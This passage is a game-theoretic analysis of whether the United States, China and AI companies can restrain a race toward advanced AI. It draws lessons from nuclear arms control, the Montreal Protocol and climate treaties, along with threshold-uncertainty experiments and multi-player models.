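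In the earlier example, two firms' profits grew by 10% a year if both raced and 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Suppose that the 10% consists of 20% growth from a firm's own progress minus a 10% loss from its rival's. If the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is above the safety level, there are two limits:

- Below 5%, only racing is an equilibrium. By racing, either firm can secure at least what mutual racing would give it, and that is more than pacing offers.
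- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A firm that slowed down alone would sacrifice half of its own 20% growth, which is more than the risk it would avoid.
- Above 10%, racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never did.

The lowest range is a deadlock, the middle one is a stag hunt, and the highest is close to harmony. None is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other speed up and can respond immediately, so neither gets the temptation payoff, T. In the middle range, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to sustain pacing if the firms start level.

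In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level. The leader slows down or pauses until either its rival or safety research catches up, though if the risk grows with distance, it may first push a little further ahead. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety research has caught up and then advance at the speed of that research. The leader therefore has to hold back first and give up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down and then finds that its rival will never stop racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. But that leader started with a small lead, and American officials have said they want to keep their country's lead.

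The opportunity to pace can also pass. If AI is already far above the safety level, waiting means years of lost growth under continuing danger, and even firms playing the pacing equilibrium will race. The third column below shows how far behind safety research can be before two level firms give up on it, at a discount rate of 15%:

| Annual risk above the safety level | Equilibria from a level start | Longest wait for safety research that firms accept | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
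|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing | None | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 7.5% | Racing or pacing | 2.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 15% | Pacing | 4.6 years | Any length |

The last column concerns hidden capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm's progress stays secret for a fixed time, until the firm deploys its new model. If the delay is longer than the limit, the lead a firm can build in secret makes racing the better choice even against a rival that keeps pacing, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden AI causes no danger before deployment, which is doubtful if the fear is that AI will escape its developers' control.

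Faster progress raises the risk that firms will accept. If the top speed of development doubles and safety research stays as it is, the limits on acceptable risk rise from 5% and 10% to 15% and 30%, because firms give up much more growth in a year of restraint. If AI doubles the speed of safety research too, the limits still double, to 10% and 20%. Pacing becomes harder to sustain unless the risk rises at least as quickly as the limits.

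These players are firms that care only about profit. Concern for wider losses would make a government accept less risk, but the security value of a lead might make it accept more.

### From deadlock to stag hunt

The firms in that model can retaliate because they can resume racing whenever they like. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. In their model, the danger comes only from developing new AI, so neither firm faces further risk once both have stopped.

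Keep the 20% and 10% from the last example, and let the annual risk start at zero and rise by two percentage points with each year of development. The rivalry then passes through three games:

- For the first five years, the risk is below 10%, and both firms gain by continuing together.
- From year 5 to year 10, they would be better off stopping together. But a firm that continued alone would gain 20% a year at a risk below 20%, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
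- After year 10, continuing alone no longer pays. Each firm prefers to stop if the other does, so this is a stag hunt.

If the firms can see each other stop, both stop in year 10, because either can stop first knowing that the other will see it and have no reason to go on. By then, the probability that a disaster has already happened is 63%, compared with 22% if they had stopped in year 5. Growing danger eventually makes restraint self-enforcing, but in this example that happens far too late.

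Even the late stop depends on information and trust. Racing forever can be an equilibrium, with disaster certain, if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped or if each strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and restore it only once detection is very fast.

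### Does a window for agreement open?

As AI improves, its dangers should become easier to see, which favours restraint. But the prize also becomes larger and nearer, and rivals have less time to respond to a violation. The condition from the RAND model puts these forces together. In the rows below, the numbers are invented, and retaliation can sustain restraint if the fourth column is no higher than the third:

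| Danger (*c*) | Value of a head start | Highest chance that restraint survives | Chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds | Can restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6% | 10% | No: the danger seems too small |
| 1 | 1.6 | 63% | 20% | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 40% | No: the prize is too large and too near |
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 40% | Yes: fear has grown with the prize |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 23% | Yes: the rival responds in half the time |

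The first three rows show that restraint becomes possible when governments recognize the danger and stops being possible as the race nears its end. The last two show that it may become possible again. If *c* rises above the value of a head start, the game becomes a stag hunt, and restraint no longer depends on the threat of retaliation, although it still depends on trust.

Aschenbrenner gives a reason to doubt that the window will open at all. He argues that if both governments understand AI well enough to take its risks seriously, they will also understand that economic and military predominance is at stake. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that Washington and Beijing are already in Tan's "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears its rival's victory more. That goes beyond the evidence, since neither government has said that it considers its own AI projects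 that dangerous.

Some evidence could also raise *c* without making the prize look larger. A powerful system that its developers failed to control would be worth less to them. If fear and the prize grow in proportion, the limit in the third column does not change, and the window closes because time runs short.

The heads of AI companies became more open to restraint during 2026. When asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown, with support from Hassabis and other company heads. These statements don't bind any government, but they suggest that people close to the technology think capability is advancing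 faster than safety, and that the time left for an agreement may be short.

Nobody can use these models to predict when the window for cooperation will close, because that depends on payoffs nobody has measured and on how quickly rivals can detect and respond to a violation. Governments can improve that speed in advance, but if they wait until the danger is obvious to start building the means of detection, AI may by then have advanced too far for them to respond in time. Even an agreement reached earlier would leave less and less time to respond to violations, as Gan found for a pause.

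## What do nuclear, ozone and climate cooperation show?

Governments have faced other dangers that none of them could remove alone. They limited nuclear weapons slowly and incompletely, almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and have not yet stopped the build-up of greenhouse gases. The payoffs differed from case to case, and a treaty changed them in the most successful case, ozone.

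### Nuclear weapons: two games at once

Game theorists commonly modelled the US-Soviet arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon notes that these theorists treated arms control as a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. In Lewis Richardson's older model, each state armed automatically in response to the other's weapons, without making any choices.

A crisis over using the weapons, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was a game of chicken. The two games needed different remedies. Treaties limited the number of weapons, while the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 made it easier to avoid a war by mistake. The United States and China agreed in 2026 on a channel for AI incidents that serves the same purpose as the direct line.

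*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines three ways to slow an arms race. A state can act unilaterally, rivals can bargain tacitly by responding to each other's conduct, or they can negotiate. The best choice depends partly on the game. In a stag hunt, a unilateral cut may be enough to start both states moving towards mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will exploit the cut unless it expects retaliation. In a deadlock, none of the three can work.

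Uncertainty complicates all three strategies. Downs and his colleagues distinguish four sources of it, and each has a likely counterpart in AI:

| Source of uncertainty | Nuclear example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | Khrushchev's boasts about missile production | A government that hides or exaggerates its best model's abilities |
| Imperfect intelligence | The US Air Force's belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead | Poor knowledge of a rival's unreleased models |
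| Problems of interpretation | Missile defences, which can protect a victim or shield an attacker from retaliation | An AI system that finds weaknesses in computer networks |
| Problems of control | Armed forces that depart from their government's policy | A company that continues work its government promised to stop |

The last source may matter more for AI, because private companies do most of the frontier development. Downs and colleagues drew their examples from 19th- and 20th-century races that did not end in war. Such cases can show how rivals slowed a race, but not how often rivals succeed in slowing one.

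The superpowers signed their first limits on strategic arms in 1972, 27 years after the first atomic bomb. By then each could retaliate after an attack, so hiding a few missiles would have gained either side very little. The payoff from cheating while the other side complied (T) was therefore close to the payoff from mutual compliance (R). In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, where T was 6.6 and R was 6, deterring a breakout required a 37.5% chance of timely detection. That requirement would fall to 9% if T were 6.1, and rise to 80% if T were 10 because a successful breakout would be decisive.

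Agreed limits therefore gave inspectors and satellites a definite number to check, and left both sides with enough weapons that a small violation didn't matter. A cap on AI training would also give inspectors a number to check, but a small violation could still be harmful. Nuclear technology was also easier to monitor than AI because, as Vaynman and Volpe note in Kreps and colleagues' collection, it has visible facilities and narrow uses.

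### Ozone: why the United States went first

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States, which used nearly half of the world's CFCs, banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments resisted, especially Britain, where the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries had great influence.

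Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the American position with estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He takes them from *Environment and Statecraft*, a 2003 book by the economist Scott Barrett. They compare the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these chemicals, with the United States making the same cuts alone:

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefit to the United States | Cost | Net benefit |
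|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties act | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so its payoff from cutting alone (S) was far above its payoff if nobody cut (P). If its own cuts were worth about as much when others also cut, it would have gained only about 2,202 by leaving the cuts to them, so its payoff from joint cuts (R) was also above its payoff from free-riding (T). For the United States the game was therefore harmony, in which cutting is the better choice whatever others do. Sunstein therefore denies that ozone was a standard prisoner's dilemma, and points out that many countries cut more than the treaty required.

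But American restraint alone would not have saved the ozone layer. The EPA expected 50% of it to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty. So even a government with good reason to restrain itself can need an agreement to get the result it wants.

Other countries had less to gain. A rough worldwide estimate for 1987 to 2060 puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of about five to one. The American ratio was 170 to one, though over a much longer period. Developing countries were using more CFCs each year, had done little to cause the problem, and did not think cuts were worth the expense. To them, the best outcome could seem to be using cheap CFCs while other countries cut back.

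### Ozone: how the treaty changed the game for everyone else

In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's design with much of its success. Under a 1990 amendment, rich countries paid poor countries' extra costs of complying. Members also banned trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and products containing them.

Suppose ten countries face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 3 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.5. A country that acts alone therefore loses 2.5, but if all ten act, each gains 2.

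Now suppose that trade with each other country is worth 1, and that members and non-members stop trading. A country that joins loses its trade with outsiders, and one that stays out loses its trade with members:

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.5 | Stay out |
| 3 | −5.5 | Stay out |
| 5 | −1.5 | Stay out |
| 6 | 0.5 | Join |
| 9 | 6.5 | Join |

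The game is now a stag hunt with two equilibria, one with every country in the treaty and one with none. A country gains by joining once six of the other nine have joined. If the members covered a newcomer's whole cost, five would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) likewise conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game. The ban makes joining worthwhile only when the group is already large, so something else has to bring in the first members.

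Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. A government could therefore ratify without worrying that it would be bound while most of the market stayed outside.

A threat to restrict trade also has to be credible. Barrett (1999) argues that this one was, because without restrictions production would have moved to non-members, hurting the members' industries and undoing their cuts. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and the hint worked. In November 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, ending North Korea's legal trade in one group of chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*.

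Substitutes for CFCs and a visible warning made cooperation on ozone easier. A 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The following year DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes. DuPont earned little from CFCs and could expect to sell their replacements abroad. Once its opposition faded, the governments compromised on a 50% cut, between the freeze Europe wanted and the 95% cut the United States had proposed. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate the main CFCs.

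UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports that the Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, covering every country in the world, and that ozone-depleting substances have been reduced by 99%. UNEP expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. By May 2023, rich countries had paid nearly $5.1 billion into the fund for poorer ones.

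The nearest AI equivalent to the trade ban would be a group of countries that sold advanced chips and access to frontier models only to one another. Their threat to exclude other countries could be credible, as in the ozone case, because without exclusion, restraint inside the group would drive developers and data centres to countries outside it. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would join partly to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. The cartel would aim to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware, rather than to slow development.

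Exclusion is a strong incentive for a country that depends on imported chips, but a much weaker one for China, which is building its own supply and has a large domestic market. A ban also does nothing to restrain the leader if the leader has the chips.

### Climate: many members, small cuts

Most scholars have treated climate change as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with the whole world. Barrett argues that this leads to treaties that are "broad but shallow". To deter a large violation, the other parties have to threaten a large punishment, which usually hurts them too. The violator knows they would rather forgive it and renegotiate. So governments agree to cuts small enough that weak threats can enforce them.

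His argument implies that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the most benefit. But this depends on the number of players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two patient players can sustain full cooperation despite the temptation to renegotiate, but three or more may not be able to. This favours an AI agreement if the United States and China are the only parties that matter.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits only for industrialized countries, and only for five years. Canada had to reduce its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2006 it was 28% above that target. New Zealand had to hold its emissions at the 1990 level but exceeded it by 26%. The treaty contained no effective penalty for either country. Barrett concludes that its negotiators should have asked which obligations they could enforce before bargaining over emission limits.

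A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would have been difficult to apply to greenhouse gases. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases, and two identical goods may have caused very different emissions. AI is somewhere in between, because an advanced chip is easy to identify but a product made with the help of a forbidden model looks like any other.

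Conditional promises did not solve the problem either. In 2009 Japan's prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, offered to cut emissions by 25% by 2020 if all the major economies accepted ambitious targets. Barrett reads such offers as a sign that countries would gain by acting together, but the offers failed for lack of enforcement. Demis Hassabis made a similar offer when he said he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. His answer is evidence that he prefers mutual cooperation (R) to mutual defection (P), but it gives his rivals no assurance.

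Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own pledges and review one another's progress. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this arrangement in an experiment. According to Barrett's lecture slides, review led groups to propose higher targets and, indirectly, led players to pledge more, but it didn't increase their contributions. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett says countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies have the same weakness, so more ambitious wording would be poor evidence of more restraint.

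### What if everyone knew where disaster began?

Gradual warming gives each country a reason to leave cutting emissions to others. A catastrophic threshold might change that, because a country has a strong reason to do its part if its failure would push the world past it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea with 400 German students in groups of ten.

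Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip given earned each member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15, which stood for the catastrophe.

The game is a stag hunt, in which giving is a student's best choice only if enough of the others give too. If the other nine give 15 chips each, the tenth student's 15 chips cost €6 but bring back €0.75 and prevent the €15 loss. If the others give nothing, the tenth student cannot reach 150 chips alone, so giving nothing is best.

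If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 added, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Each student does better by letting someone else pay, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

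The students could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding. When they knew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe, 18 of 20 groups reached it, and the other two each failed because one student broke a pledge. When they didn't know the threshold, all 20 groups failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm when groups knew the threshold. All ten such groups succeeded, even though the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

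How much uncertainty can cooperation survive? If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, a chip within that range returns 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the cost of €1 only if *w* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups of ten for each range:

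| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Behaviour changed sharply between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the model predicts.

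Groups contribute more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg report that groups gave an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 with a known threshold. The uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half, but the average was still well below 100, the lowest the threshold could be. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match across the three papers, so they probably come from the same groups and don't independently confirm each other.

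*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that uncertainty hurt cooperation, especially when players did not know the odds. Groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

### The unknown danger point in AI

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would escape human control, or whether there is a single such level, and nobody can give reliable odds. The same reasoning can be applied to two states that each decide whether to take another step in capability. Suppose that the step is worth 8 to the state that takes it and costs its rival 6. If either takes it, they may pass the danger point, and each would then lose 100. They are sure that the danger point lies somewhere within the next *w* steps, with equal probability for each:

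| *w* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −92 | 0 | −98 | −106 | Stag hunt (assurance threshold 8%) |
| 10 | −2 | 0 | −8 | −16 | Stag hunt (assurance threshold 80%) |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 7 | 0 | 1 | −7 | Deadlock |

The two governments are equally certain of disaster in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in what the governments know about where it lies. The stag hunt ends when *w* exceeds 12.5, which is the loss from disaster divided by the value of a step. A government could therefore sincerely believe that AI will become catastrophic if nobody stops, and still prefer to build the next model.

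If *w* starts at 20 and the states decide one step at a time, the game becomes a stag hunt after eight safe steps, because only 12 possible places for the danger point remain. There is a 40% chance that they pass the danger point before then. If the loss from disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the game would be a stag hunt for any *w* up to 125, so governments that regard extinction as vastly worse than losing the race can cooperate despite great uncertainty.

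The experiments leave out some of what makes cooperation on AI difficult. No student could win a lasting advantage over the others, so they had less reason to defect than rival states would. But they made one decision with no chance to respond, while states can watch each other and proceed in stages. The small number of players in AI also makes cooperation easier. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that climate policy can become a coordination game when avoiding disaster requires a few large emitters, such as China and the United States, to act. Each of these two states is at least as indispensable for AI as for climate.

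Governments could agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on training compute. This would define a violation, but crossing it would not automatically bring disaster, whereas crossing the students' known threshold did. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural threat is too vague to deter countries, they need to create their own penalties, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

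### How close are the comparisons?

The three cases resemble AI in different respects:

| | Nuclear arms race | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Players that matter most** | Two | A few large producers and users | Many large emitters | Two states and a handful of companies |
| **Can others see cheating?** | Large missiles, yes; warheads, much less | Mostly, through trade records and air samples | Mostly, from fuel use | Large data centres, yes; what they compute, much less |
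| **Prize for defecting** | Small once both can retaliate | Small and temporary savings | Cheaper energy while it lasts | Possibly decisive and permanent |
| **Safe substitute** | None for deterrence | Yes, and cheap | Yes for many uses | Partial: existing and specialized AI |
| **Warning before disaster** | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and several crises | The Antarctic ozone hole | Rising temperatures, but uncertain tipping points | Incidents so far, and perhaps no clear final warning |

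Scientists can check the emissions that countries report under the ozone treaty against measurements of the atmosphere, and the parties are now investigating a discrepancy for one chemical, HFC-23. AI governance lacks this advantage because a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air.

On a hopeful reading, heavily armed enemies who barely trusted each other managed to limit an arms race, and ozone negotiators overcame free riding by designing a treaty that almost every country wanted to join. An AI agreement would need fewer essential members than a climate treaty, and its members could control advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could also start with a modest limit and tighten it, as they did with CFCs.

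A sceptic would answer that each success depended on something AI may not offer. Nuclear rivals could tolerate an undetected violation by the other side because they could still retaliate. CFC producers could sell other products, whereas the leading AI companies depend on frontier models for their business. Today's systems may supply many of AI's benefits, but they are no substitute for a lead over a rival. The superpowers took 27 years to agree on their first limits on strategic weapons, far longer than many AI developers expect building superintelligence to take.

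The sceptical reading is stronger for a halt to frontier development, because whoever broke the halt could gain a permanent advantage, and no trade penalty could then be enforced against them. The hopeful reading is more persuasive for narrower rules, such as testing and incident reporting, where access to a large market may be worth more than the gains from cheating. The ozone treaty also began with an advantage that neither kind of AI agreement has yet had. Its most powerful supporter had already cut its own use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and had an official estimate that it would gain from cuts even if no other country made them.

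## How far can two-player models be trusted?

The simple payoff table has two players, each a single decision-maker with two choices and correct beliefs about the other. An analyst sets the payoff for each outcome. The table leaves out repeated play and unequal positions, either of which can turn one game into another. Changing its other assumptions sometimes reverses a conclusion and sometimes only changes a number.

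### More than two players

Suppose that restraint works only if every state restrains, so that one racer spoils it for all. Keep the payoffs of the RAND stag hunt with *c* = 3, in which a state does better to restrain if it is at least 53% sure that nobody else will race. If each of the other states restrains independently with probability 0.9, the number of states makes a large difference:

| Other states | Chance that all of them restrain | How likely each must be to restrain for the total to reach 53% |
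|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 53% |
| 2 | 81% | 73% |
| 4 | 66% | 85% |
| 9 | 39% | 93% |

Restraint is clearly the better choice for a state facing one other state, but racing is better when it faces nine, even if the payoffs are the same and it trusts each of the others just as much.

The 39% figure holds only if the states decide independently. If they all respond to the same warning, or to a treaty that binds nobody until everyone has joined, their choices will tend to match, and the chance that all nine restrain could be much closer to 90%.

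The result also depends on which states have to hold back. If only two of the ten can build frontier AI, only those two need to, and each is back to a 90% chance. This is the best defence of treating AI as a game between the United States and China, but it may not hold for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* puts those two countries at the forefront, but also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. It predicts that better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The least cautious developer could then decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If 72 projects could build superintelligence and each was 99% likely to hold back, there would be only a 48% chance that all of them did.

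Needing restraint from two particular states is different from needing it from any group of a certain size. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) compares seven-player games in which one, four or all seven players must contribute. Suppose that restraint by any eight of ten states would be enough. If a state thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold back, it should expect a 77% chance that at least eight of them will, so it is tempted to race and leave restraint to them. Besides trusting one another, the states then have to settle which two are exempt, much as in chicken. This version fits dangers that build up with the number of racers, but not a superintelligence that could escape from a single project.

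More players can also worsen a race without changing its form. In Gan's model of competing AI laboratories, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each additional laboratory gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each laboratory considers a smaller share of the danger when it makes its decisions.

### Who is "the United States"?

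Suppose that the American government puts *c* at 3, while the company building the AI puts it at 1 because it can't lose more than the company is worth. With the other payoffs unchanged, the government is in a stag hunt and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. The company would gain 0.6 by racing while everyone else held back. To keep a treaty, the government therefore has to reduce the company's payoff from racing by more than 0.6, perhaps by fining it or controlling its chips. If the government can do that, treating the country as one player does little harm. If it can't, or won't, the treaty fails even though both governments wanted it.

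In September 2026, the American government was leaving much of the decision to companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms that company leaders got at the White House as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord that six companies signed that day has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

Casting governments as cautious and companies as reckless oversimplifies both. Players in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' role-playing sessions generally portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. But some real company heads were calling for a slowdown in the same month that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

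Companies can also influence the numbers that a government puts in its table. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the largest technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the same idea to oppose regulation at home. A company's interest in an argument doesn't make it false, but it is a reason for officials to get estimates of the prize and the danger from others too.

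A country may even have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose that three groups share the decision:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security officials**, who want a lead | T | R | P |
| **Diplomats**, who fear that a lone American race would provoke an attack | R | P | T |
| **A company** that wins contracts because there is a foreign rival | P | T | R |

Two of the three prefer T to R, two prefer R to P, and two prefer P to T. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so an analyst can't tell from the table which game "the United States" is playing. A president can end the cycle by deciding alone, but the ranking is then the president's and may change at the next election.

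### Speed and safety as matters of degree

Governments can slow down without stopping. Suppose each state picks a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (an all-out race). Its payoff is 12 times its own speed, minus 2 times its rival's, minus a shared danger of 8 times the cube of their average speed. Because of the cube, most of the danger comes at high speed. Raising the average speed from 0 to 0.5 adds 1 to the danger, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 7.

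If the only choices are 0 and 1, then T = 11, P = 2, R = 0 and S = −3. This is a deadlock, and an analyst would conclude that the states have nothing to agree on. Yet each would get 4 if both went at half speed, twice what they get from racing. Suppose, as before, that a state caught breaking an agreement ends up in a mutual race:

| Agreed speed | Payoff if both comply | Payoff from racing undetected | Chance of timely detection needed |
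|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 0 | 11 | No agreement: both prefer to race |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 32% |

A slowdown is therefore sometimes possible where a full pause is not, and a modest slowdown needs much less verification than a drastic one. But a modest slowdown might be harder to verify, since inspectors can recognize an idle data centre more easily than one running at three-quarters of its capacity.

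This reversal depends on danger rising more than proportionally with speed. If the danger were 8 times the average speed, both states would do best at full speed, and no partial agreement would help. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, also a partial restraint, works for a similar reason, since AI in their model is dangerous only when it outruns safety research.

Slowing down a little may remove only part of the risk. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed the common pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If a common rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

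States and companies also choose how much effort to put into safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models this choice by dividing a developer's resources between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the result as

safety = constant × (safety spending)^α / performance^θ.

If θ is above zero, more capable AI costs more to make equally safe. With α and θ both at 0.5, for example, a developer that doubles its AI's performance must double its safety spending to keep the AI as safe as before.

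Rules on safety effort alone can also lead developers to go faster. If safety research in Gan's model became 25% more productive and speed stayed the same, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. The September accord could have a similar weakness, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

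### Mistakes about the rival

A wrong belief changes a state's choice only if the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the stag hunt with *c* = 3, suppose a government's rival is 60% likely to restrain. A government that puts the figure at 70% still makes the right choice, which is to restrain, but one that puts it at 50% races. Governments can also misjudge a rival's strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk.

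Players may not be fully rational either. Suppose even a well-meaning rival races by mistake 10% of the time, because an agency disobeys orders or officials misread a report. No state can then be more than 90% sure of its rival's restraint. Cooperation is still possible at *c* = 3, where the assurance threshold is 53%, but not at *c* = 1.7, where it is 94%.

People also respond to more than the size of the danger. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* based their choices partly on their opponent's last move and their own position in the race. If officials behave the same way, a rival's move could speed up a race even though nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

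### Does talk of a race create one?

Believing that AI development is a race may help to make it one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that describing it as a race carries this risk, among others. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further, arguing that the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma.

In the RAND model, talk of a race could start one in two ways. In the stag hunt with *c* = 3, speeches about beating China might lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint, from 60% to 50%, and both would race. Or the speeches might convince officials that the prize is bigger, and if they came to value winning at more than 17 instead of 10, racing would be dominant. If the game is already a prisoner's dilemma, both states race however they describe it. So the claim that talk starts a race assumes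 that the states would otherwise be in a stag hunt or something close to it.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, and several critics of the race story accept this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announcement that it was aiming for global leadership in AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes much of the race story but calls the competition real. The article in Beijing Review also concedes that the competition is real.

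Yet two countries can be real rivals without racing to superintelligence. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to put AI to use in the economy and in national security. A country could win those without building the most capable model. An article in The Wire China argues that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to if the American account of the rivalry takes hold. China's recent efforts to catch up make it less certain that the country is holding back, but they could help it in any of these races.

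Arbel and Tokson's evidence is mostly about the prize for winning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. If a leader's advances help its rival this much, the leader gains less from racing than it expects. This is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that words caused the race. Arbel and Tokson also accept that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, and that AI that can improve itself exponentially might produce a lasting lead.

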